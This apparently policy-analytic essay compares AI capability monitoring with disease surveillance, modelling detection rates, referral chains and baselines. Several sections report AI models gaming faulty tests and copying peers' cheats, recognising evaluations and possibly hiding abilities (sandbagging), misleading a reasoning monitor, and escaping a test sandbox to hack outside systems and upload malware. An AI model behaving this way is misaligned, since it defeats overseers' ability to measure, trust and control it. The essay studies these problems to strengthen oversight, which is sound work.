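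total detection = *q*[1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*)] + (1 − *q*)*t*.

This simplifies to *t* + *qs*(1 − *t*). Broad watching catches a share *t* of all advances, and close testing adds the listed ones that broad watching missed. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

| | *q* | *s* | *t* | Total detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.704 |
| Better close testing | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.732 |
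| Better broad watching | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.778 |

The third row has the highest total, but *t* rose by 20 percentage points there, while *s* rose by only 5 in the second. Differentiating the formula gives the value of a small improvement in each:

value of *s* = *q*(1 − *t*) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

value of *t* = 1 − *qs* = 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

Raising *s* by one percentage point therefore adds 0.56 points to total detection, and raising *t* by one point adds 0.37. Close testing is the better use of effort unless raising *s* by a point takes more than about 1.5 times as much effort as raising *t* by a point through broad watching.

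Improving close testing further may well be expensive, because a programme that already catches 90% of listed advances has only the hardest ones left to find. Suppose a developer could cut either method's misses by a tenth. For close testing, misses would fall from 10% to 9%, adding 0.56 percentage points to total detection. For broad watching, they would fall from 80% to 72%, adding about 3 points. Broad watching would then be the better use of money unless its cut cost more than five times as much. But spending more may not reduce its misses at all, because hiring more watchers won't help if an ability leaves no visible sign until somebody uses it.

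### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the two methods fail for unrelated reasons. But both could miss an ability that a model hides whenever it detects signs of monitoring. In the worst case, broad watching finds nothing in the listed domains that close testing missed, so total detection is *qs* + (1 − *q*)*t*, or 0.69.

That is only slightly below 0.704, but the marginal values change more. A point of *s* is now worth 0.70 and a point of *t* only 0.30, so close testing is the better use of effort even if a point of *s* takes up to 2.3 times as much effort as a point of *t*.

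The methods could also make up for each other's weaknesses. OpenAI has a research category for "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real conditions. If a model did this only in formal tests, close testing could miss an ability that the model still showed its users.

The best split also depends heavily on *q*. The next table keeps *s* at 0.9 and *t* at 0.2.

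| *q* | Total detection | Value of a point of *s* | Value of a point of *t* | Close testing is better if its cost per point is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.7 times that of broad watching |
| 0.7 | 0.704 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 0.848 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 3.8 times |

Nobody knows *q*. Monitors would overestimate it if they used the share of detected advances that fell in listed domains, because they miss most unlisted advances. With the starting values, that share would be 0.644 ÷ 0.704, or about 91%, although the true figure is 70%.

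A developer could at least roughly estimate *t* by withholding its hacking test results from the team responsible for broad watching and recording whether that team noticed the next big advance in hacking on its own. The estimate would probably be too optimistic for unlisted domains, because everyone on the team already knows that hacking matters.

### The capacity to investigate

The model leaves out the people who investigate alarms. New York's staff could follow up on only a few of their syndromic signals, and China's pneumonia system became overloaded when doctors reported more patients. WHO warns that event-based surveillance "may overwhelm the public health system" and says countries need staff to sort and verify reports and assess the risk.

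Suppose broad watching produces 20 alarms a month when *t* is 0.2, and investigators can handle 25. The developer then lowers its alarm thresholds, which raises *t* to 0.4 and the number of alarms to 100. If investigators can't tell which alarms are real, they examine a random quarter of them, and the effective value of *t* falls to 0.1. Lowering the thresholds therefore reduces total detection from 0.704 to 0.667.

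In general, if there are *A* alarms and staff can investigate only *C* of them, the effective value of *t* is

*t* × *C* ÷ *A*.

Once investigators are fully occupied, extra sensitivity helps only if it raises *t* by a larger proportion than it raises the number of alarms. A low-effort first check can help more. If it cut the 100 alarms to 25 but wrongly discarded a tenth of the real alarms, *t* would be 0.36 and total detection would be 0.763.

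Vague reporting rules could overwhelm investigators with reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for telling the American government about AI abilities that have both beneficial and dangerous uses. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought existing definitions of these abilities were too vague. Companies might then report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, or too little, if they feared that legal protections wouldn't cover a report.

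WHO suggests relying on selected, well-connected people in a community, such as health volunteers and religious leaders, because reports from everyone could overburden the system. An AI developer could name one person on each research team to collect colleagues' observations and pass on the puzzling ones.

### From a weak signal to a listed domain

A referral chain for AI could have four steps, with a separate rule for retiring domains.

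| Step | What happens | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Someone reports behaviour or use that they can't explain | Developers' staff, users, outside researchers |
| Quick check | Staff look for faults, duplicate reports and publicity, and try to reproduce the behaviour | The developer, or a national coordinator for outside reports |
| Targeted test | Specialists run a controlled evaluation and compare the model with older ones | The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI or an independent laboratory |
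| New listed domain | A panel writes a case definition and adds the test to the routine set | The developer's safety committee, with a public body setting common definitions |

O'Brien and colleagues propose a system that covers much of this chain. "Finders", such as developers and independent researchers, would send reports to a government coordinator, who would pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies able to respond. The design borrows from how security researchers disclose software flaws. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a summary of the idea by the think tank IAPS, names the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, as the coordinator.

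Outside researchers would also need somewhere to send their findings. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standardised reports of AI flaws to everyone affected. A new ability is not necessarily a flaw, so the report form would need a field for new abilities.

Some of the chain already exists inside companies. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers Californian and European rules, describes a procedure for safety incidents. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess the incident's severity, investigate its cause and decide whether the law requires an external report. A surprising ability that has harmed nobody might not qualify as an incident, so it might never enter this process.

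The handover to government is weaker. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo on early warning, no American agency is clearly responsible for responding to particular kinds of AI threat. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, reports that government and industry have fairly well-developed arrangements for sharing information about cyber threats but no established mechanism for biological ones. An ability in an unlisted domain would be even harder to assign to an agency, so the coordinator should name a responsible one as soon as it opens a case.

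### Adding and retiring domains

The panel would need criteria for adding a domain. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

1. Someone can describe a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Evaluators can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
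4. People could not already cause the harm with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

The second condition is hard for a newly discovered ability to meet, since nobody will have built a test for it. OpenAI's research categories partly solve this by including capabilities for study before researchers can measure them rigorously. A deadline for reviewing each capability would stop it from staying in a research category indefinitely.

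Monitoring programs also need a rule for when to stop tracking a domain, as the case of persuasion shows. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it judged that the risks did not meet the criteria for inclusion, and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. The *Frontier Governance Framework* now lists harmful manipulation among its four risk categories, but OpenAI says that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

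In effect, the company has replaced close testing of persuasion with broad monitoring. This makes sense for influence campaigns, which investigators can recognise from the behaviour of many accounts, but it won't show how persuasive a model is before people start using it.

Evaluators could retire a domain when its test results no longer affect any decision, perhaps because every new model has the ability and developers apply the same safeguards to all of them. A perfect score alone is a bad reason to retire a domain, because it shows that the ability is present. Once a domain is retired, evaluators could replace frequent testing with a cheap annual test, publish their reasons and state in advance what result would make them resume frequent testing. WHO similarly advises that, before requiring doctors to report every case of a common illness, officials should consider whether a sentinel sample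 would meet the same need with less work.

### What the 7-1-7 target has shown

Outbreak planners use a target called "7-1-7" for how fast such a chain should run. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible authority within one day of detection. Officials then have seven days to complete the early response, which includes starting an investigation and confirming the cause in a laboratory. Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* explains that earlier assessments measured whether a country had a laboratory or a surveillance system, rather than how quickly it caught and contained its last outbreak. More than 90 countries were using or piloting the target by 2024–25.

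*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,435 events in Thailand. The 7-1-7 Alliance, which promotes the target, combined the Thai results with four other studies in *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) and concluded that no health system meets the target every time. It also analysed vaccine-preventable diseases in *7-1-7 data insights* (2026).

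| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response completed in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 in five countries, 2018–22 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 1,435 in Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable disease in 12 countries | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |

The rows are not directly comparable because officials in the five-country study chose events to represent the risks they faced rather than sampling at random. All three rows also omit outbreaks that nobody noticed, so the detection figures make surveillance look better than it is.

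The Thai study suggests that listing a disease helps with notification and response but not with detection. Thai law names 13 dangerous diseases that people must report within three hours. Watakulsin and colleagues found that 95% of events involving these diseases met the one-day target for notification and 99% met the target for response, well above the figures for all events. Only 71% met the target for detection, compared with 85% of all events.

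Listing therefore seems to help more after detection than before it. The definitions may explain part of the gap. Detection time is counted from the first patient's symptoms if the disease is normally absent, but only from when cases rise above the baseline if it is always present.

Familiarity also seems to help. In Zambia, 60% of cholera events met the full target, compared with 33% of events involving mpox or unfamiliar hazards, although the 7-1-7 Alliance compared only 35 outbreaks there. But vaccine-preventable diseases are among the best understood, and officials completed the response on time in only 39% of those outbreaks, compared with 60% of others. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance, the delays were mainly in starting the response and getting laboratory confirmation.

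Two AI cases from 2026 show a similar contrast between listed and unlisted problems. Hacking was a listed domain. OpenAI staff evaluated Astra for a few days, and the company published its August warning the day after they reached their conclusion. That would meet the one-day target, although nobody outside the company knows when Astra first acquired the ability.

By contrast, before the Hugging Face intrusion, no listed domain covered agents pooling their work. Most of the delay in that case came after OpenAI's staff had seen the first sign, so a better referral route would have helped more than a more sensitive detector.

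### Should nearly everything go to listed threats?

There is a reasonable case for spending almost the whole budget on listed threats. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. If it is right and the list includes nearly all of them, *q* is high and broad watching would find little else. Developers can also prepare safeguards for a named threat before a model reaches the threshold. Close testing has already detected important advances in hacking, but nobody has measured how well broad watching detects new abilities. A test for a known threat also sometimes finds a related unknown one, as happened with the two Californian children.

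The weak point is the assumption that the list is nearly complete. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its own list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised a dedicated effort to find "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version has no section on these, although it provides for reviews of the list when significant new information appears. Requiring a plausible route to severe harm keeps the list manageable but excludes any danger that nobody has thought of. Most AI tests also have no equivalent of the "unknown subtype" result that revealed the Californian virus.

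Supporters of broad watching can point to a benefit that the model leaves out. Once evaluators find an unlisted ability, they can add it to the list and test closely for later advances in the same domain. With the starting values, this raises the chance of detecting each later advance from 20% to 92%. If three more advances followed, evaluators would expect to detect about 2.8 of them instead of 0.6. A single early discovery could therefore justify a lot of watching that finds nothing.

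But this benefit depends on someone following up the first signal. WHO's core methods for finding a new virus are human reporters, laboratories and investigations, so a developer that bought anomaly-detection software without hiring investigators would be copying the optional part of the design. It would be better to hire a few investigators first and reserve some of their time for unexplained reports. They would be useful even if *q* were high, because they could also follow up strange results from the tests of listed domains.

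## Where does the comparison with disease fail?

Disease surveillance depends on how disease behaves as well as on good methods. An outbreak starts with a few people, serious infections usually make somebody visibly ill, and a virus doesn't behave differently because a laboratory is testing for it. AI capabilities differ from disease in all three ways. Monitors can work around some of these differences, and one could help them.

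### A new model has no early cases

The slow start of an outbreak gives officials time to act. In the main example that St-Onge and colleagues modelled, infections double every 3.4 days, so ten cases would grow to a million in about eight weeks. Designers of sentinel networks look for the places an infection reaches first during those weeks. A popular AI model can reach a million people on the day of its release. If nobody outside the company has access before then, no choice of monitoring sites among its users would give an earlier warning.

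Unlike an outbreak, a model release happens on a date that the developer chooses. Evaluators can test a model while only the company's staff have it, and the UK government says its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems both before and after deployment. The time for testing may be short, though. AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra in November took four days, which is enough for prepared tests but leaves little time to look for abilities that nobody has thought of.

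Users' knowledge of a model also spreads gradually. Someone finds a request that works surprisingly well and tells others, who try it themselves. Analysts who track usage could notice this spread early, although the model would have had the ability since its release.

Behaviour can also pass directly from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents counted as cheating if they made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

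When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of their code, which labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

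Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

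This looks much like an outbreak, and monitors could borrow methods from epidemiology, such as paying most attention to agents whose work many others read. But the cheating did not all come from one source. In each network, only six of the 191 agents that were free to choose (about 3%) were neighbours of the planted cheater, so copying it cannot explain why 11% cheated in the first round. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test also led agents to cheat. When agents saw six such failures, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Cheating that starts separately in many agents would be harder to stop by tracing it back to a first case.

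The cheating also depended heavily on the setting. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents were given a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. About four-fifths of all the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

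Vaid's experiments give only indirect evidence about capabilities, because they measure a tendency to cheat. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. The shared record may therefore have supplied a method as well as apparent permission. Useful techniques could spread between agents in the same way, as they did before the Hugging Face intrusion. Methods for tracking contagion are promising for teams of agents, but they don't help when a new model is released.

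### Abilities that cause no symptoms

Syndromic surveillance misses people who carry a virus without feeling ill, and it also misses abilities that nobody has asked a model to use. In medicine, the solution is to test people who seem healthy, and AI evaluators can similarly test models that have given no cause for concern.

The comparison fails when evaluators choose a test. A laboratory can look for the same genetic sequence in every patient, but evaluators usually have to get a model to perform a task before they can tell that it has the ability, and their wording can affect the result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found this in *EvalDetectBench* when they measured how well models distinguish records of tests from records of real use. They searched 20 questions for the combination of up to five that worked best for each model. Questions chosen for one model could do little better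 than chance on another, and a fixed set underestimated the ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An unused ability also lasts longer than most infections, because it remains for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. Suppose one conversation in 50 million would draw out a certain ability, and people have two million conversations with the model each day. The chance that someone stumbles on the ability is about 4% a day and reaches 95% after 75 days. An ability that needs expert knowledge or special tools could stay hidden much longer. Whoever finds an ability may not realise that it is new, or may keep it secret.

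An unused AI capability harms nobody, whereas an infected person can pass on a virus without knowing it. Evaluators who find a capability before it is used can therefore prevent all of the harm, which is rarely possible once an infection is spreading.

Evaluators can also study past cases more reliably than epidemiologists can. Epidemiologists can test blood for antibodies to estimate how many people had an infection without symptoms, but antibodies fade and people die or move away. Evaluators can run a newly discovered test on every old model that someone has kept, and work out how long the ability went unnoticed. They could use records of these delays to estimate how long discovery usually takes, though the estimate would be too short because it would leave out abilities that nobody has found yet.

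Even when a model uses an ability, people may not notice. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside companies' systems in January, during a hacking test that should not have had internet access. The company did not discover this until August, while assembling records for an outside investigation.

### Nobody can take a random sample of domains

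The patients at a sentinel clinic belong to a real population, which officials can count. They can then estimate how the patients differ from that population and adjust their figures. The formula for the chance of detecting a strain relies on this link between sample and population. Capability domains are categories that people invent, so evaluators have no complete list to sample from, which statisticians call a sampling frame.

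If evaluators tested 30 domains drawn at random from a complete list and found no unexpected abilities, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one domain in ten contains such an ability. In practice, evaluators choose domains for their importance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests as covering "domains critical to national security and public safety". This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but evaluators then can't use the same calculation to draw conclusions about the domains they left out.

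The proportion of domains tested is arbitrary because it depends on how the developer divides them. A developer that tests three of the six domains on its list covers half of them. If it then splits one of those three, hacking, into finding flaws, exploiting them and avoiding detection, it covers five of eight, or 63%, without running any new tests. Virologists also disagree about classification, but they can compare genetic sequences to see how closely two viruses are related. Evaluators have no equally objective way to compare two abilities.

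A well-designed test does not solve this problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three questions: whether a test measures the intended property, whether its setting resembles real use, and what conclusions the results support. A hacking test could measure hacking ability well in a realistic setting and still support no conclusion about persuasion.

Disease networks are not random samples either. Many American sentinel clinics volunteer to report, and officials still learn a lot from them because the same kinds of clinic report every year. AI evaluators can likewise track one ability over time without knowing how many other abilities exist. They can also take random samples within a domain. If they sample programming tasks this way from a software company's records, the formula applies to that kind of task at that company.

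Conversations could also be sampled at random, but the sample would reflect what people ask for rather than what a model can do. In one study that Vaid cites, 37.2% of conversations with a widely used AI assistant concerned computing and mathematical occupations. A random sample would therefore contain a lot of programming, which evaluators already test closely, and would omit tasks that nobody has requested.

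The lack of a sampling frame also affects tests of behaviour. Anthropic describes building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use as an open research problem. A developer can at least compare the results of a behavioural test with observed use. Unlisted capabilities are harder still to assess because they don't allow that comparison.

### The usual level keeps changing

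England's emergency-department baselines draw on years of data, but AI products rarely stay the same for that long. OpenAI released two more models in the same month as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. Each release can change who uses a product and what they use it for.

Steady growth in requests can trigger repeated false alarms when the baseline is a simple average. Suppose one type of request grows by 5% a week, and analysts compare each week with the average of the previous 12. Every week will be about 35% above the baseline. If the standard deviation is 10% of the baseline, that gap is 3.5 standard deviations, enough to trigger an alarm every week. Analysts can add a growth trend to the baseline, but they may then mistake the gradual discovery of a new ability for ordinary growth.

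Sentinel tests are less vulnerable because whether a model breaks into a test network doesn't depend on what earlier models did. Forecasts based on the results are still unreliable, as AISI found when two models exceeded its trend for hacking. According to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

Developers can replay the same requests on different models, whereas epidemiologists can't expose last year's population to this year's virus. A developer could give 10,000 of this week's requests to both the current model and last year's. Any consistent difference in the quality of the answers would come from the models, because the requests are identical. The developer could also give last year's requests to the current model and compare the results with this week's, which would show how use has changed.

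Replaying works best for self-contained questions. In a long task, an agent's early actions change what it sees later, so the developer would have to recreate the websites and files that the original agent used. Somebody also has to score the answers, and users may not have agreed to this use of their conversations. Still, a modest programme of replays would probably do more to solve the baseline problem than a more complex statistical model of usage.

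### Models can recognise tests

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and the term covers suspecting a test as well as recognising one. A mutation can hide a virus from a laboratory test, but a virus can't notice the test and change its behaviour.

Li and colleagues gave 12 models a total of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and scored how well each model told them apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American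 levels within a few months.

These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, but models may also raise the subject unprompted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives this AISI figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

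A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not act on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to behaviour, in which an investigator examined the model's internal states during automated safety audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

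Experimental results differ on the size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes adding one sentence to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

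In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that all six behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one might expect. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect explanations of the test's purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

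*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reviews mixed evidence on whether a model's written thoughts about being tested affect its behavior. In one experiment, adding or removing those thoughts changed how often the model acted covertly. In another, similar changes had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness with one standard adjustment, as epidemiologists can when a test misses a known share of infections.

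Most of this evidence concerns tendencies, and the problem is less severe for capabilities. A model that recognises a test can pretend to be harmless, but it still can't solve a problem that is beyond it. Success is therefore strong evidence that a model has an ability, provided evaluators rule out cheating. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the model may not have tried.

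Repeating a test can reveal an ability that a model is deliberately hiding. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests, always hides an ability when it does, and otherwise succeeds half the time. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of revealing the ability. If recognition varies independently between attempts, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success, about the same as three attempts with a model that hides nothing. Evaluators would have to treat even one success as evidence of the ability instead of reporting a 2% success rate. If the model recognises a fixed feature of the test, however, it will hide the ability every time and repetition won't help.

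Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that simulates a programming agent at work inside an AI company. The tool substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

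One of Anthropic's incidents supports this advice, because Claude Mythos 5's stated belief was a poor guide to what it would do. During a hacking test, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

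Monitoring real use avoids some problems of formal tests, but models can affect this monitoring too. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

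Developers react to tests too. A developer that knows which tests evaluators will use can train a model on similar problems, perhaps without intending to game the tests, whereas publishing the method for an influenza test doesn't make the virus harder to detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely in tests, even if they never mention being tested.

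Evaluators can keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, but a sentinel system also needs to repeat the same test for years. A reasonable compromise would be to use a public test to follow trends and a secret one to check them. If scores rose on the public test but not on the secret one, evaluators would suspect that developers had tuned their models to the public test.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

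Epidemiologists have already dealt with data that changed because of the people and company producing them. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate influenza-like illness in the United States from internet searches, with a delay of about a day, compared with a week or two for the CDC's reports. The system was a form of syndromic surveillance because it used searches rather than diagnoses. Its target was also nonspecific. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) caution in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* that influenza-like illness doesn't necessarily follow actual influenza infections.

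Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, point out that the engineers had only 1,152 data points to match. With so many terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by coincidence. Searches about high-school basketball matched well because the basketball season coincides with the influenza season. The engineers removed such terms by hand but may have missed less obvious ones.

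The original Google Flu Trends model fit the data used to build it much better than it fit later data. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated that it accounted for 91% of the weekly variation in national illness during the period used to build it and 64% afterwards.

| Period | Version | Excess illness it estimated, compared with the CDC's figure |
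|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, first pandemic wave | Original, running live | 3% |
| Spring 2009, first pandemic wave | Rebuilt, looking back | 94% |
| Autumn 2009, second wave | Rebuilt, mostly live | 74% |
| 2012–13 season | Rebuilt, running live | 268% |

The original version of Google Flu Trends almost completely missed the 2009 pandemic, the kind of event for which an early-warning system would be most useful. The model had been trained to predict little influenza in spring, when the pandemic began. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) explains that Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 using data from the start of the pandemic. The 94% figure therefore comes from a wave that the engineers had already seen.

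Lazer and colleagues found that the rebuilt model then overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. A simple projection from old CDC data had an average error about a third smaller than the model's. Combining the CDC data with Google's estimates reduced the error to about half the model's. The searches contained useful information, but they worked best alongside slower and more reliable surveillance.

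Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause of Google Flu Trends' errors than news coverage of influenza. In June 2011, Google started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone with a cold might then follow a suggestion about influenza and add to the estimate. Many commentators blamed news coverage for making healthy people search. Lazer and colleagues thought this might have contributed in 2012–13 but could not explain errors lasting two years.

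The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches about influenza treatments, and about telling influenza from a cold, correlated closely with the errors. But nobody outside Google could rerun the old search engine to see what people would have searched for without the changes. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Olson and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for the errors, including differences between epidemics in timing, location and the ages of those affected.

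An AI developer that monitors usage would face the same difficulty. If its app starts suggesting follow-up questions, people will ask more of those questions, and the developer may mistake the increase for a sign of a new ability. The team that changes the product should therefore give the monitoring team a dated list of changes. The developer could also withhold each change from a random group of users to see how people use the app without it.

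Lazer and colleagues also warn about deliberate manipulation. Political campaigns and companies have tried to make their topics trend on social media because they know journalists are watching. If outsiders knew which requests trigger an AI developer's alerts, they could flood investigators with false alarms or spread their real activity across many accounts to keep each count low.

### A few companies hold the data

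Google never published the 45 search terms behind Google Flu Trends, so outside researchers could see that its estimates were wrong but could not fully investigate why. Outsiders who want to monitor AI have a similar problem. They can test public models, but developers usually keep usage records, unreleased models and logs of internal agents to themselves.

Even invited reviewers may have little access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR, their employer, has since obtained wider access, including transcripts and staff interviews, for an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents.

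The concentration of data also means that a developer can in principle search all of its records, whereas epidemiologists usually take samples because collecting information on every patient would be too expensive. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

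The four incidents consisted of seven runs. Assuming one transcript per run, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had only about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. Searching every transcript therefore has a large advantage over sampling when events are this rare.

But a full search finds only what it is designed to find. Anthropic's began with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed a surprising ability that a model showed offline. An earlier, smaller search had also missed the January incident because it left out some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Similarly, Olson and colleagues report that New York City's syndromic system has covered more than 95% of emergency visits since 2008, but even a full count can't reveal an outbreak that sends nobody to hospital.

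No developer can count everything, because each sees only its own users and nobody sees all use of open models. A regulator could require developers to run the same search on their records and report the totals, which would protect users' privacy better than collecting the conversations in one place. Outside auditors would still need to check the searches, perhaps by planting known examples in the records and counting how many each developer finds.

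### Which failures do the most damage?

The table lists failures that affect both designs first, and orders each group from hardest to easiest to repair. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured the damage.

| Failure | Effect on sentinel testing | Effect on syndromic monitoring | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Moderate: the test must draw the ability out | Severe: there is no sign to detect | Varied and untargeted testing |
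| Reaction | Serious: models and developers can adapt to tests | Moderate: product changes and misleading reasoning distort the data | Realistic and secret tests |
| Ownership | Moderate: outsiders may not get unreleased models | Serious: outsiders can't see usage | Legal rights of access |
| Sampling | Severe for unlisted domains, slight within listed ones | Slight | None known |
| Baselines | Slight | Serious | Replaying requests on old models |
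| Spread | Slight if testing comes before release | Moderate: there may be no early rise | Testing before release |

It is especially dangerous when a model hides an ability or nobody asks the right question, because the results can look reassuring. A monitoring team will soon notice that a bad baseline is producing false alarms, but it may never discover these other two problems.

The sampling problem affects only sentinel surveillance, but it removes any guarantee about unlisted domains, which are the main reason to add syndromic monitoring. Syndromic monitoring, in turn, misses abilities that nobody is using, because they produce no signal. An ability that is both unlisted and unused can therefore escape both designs, and untargeted testing is the only method considered here that could find it before users do.
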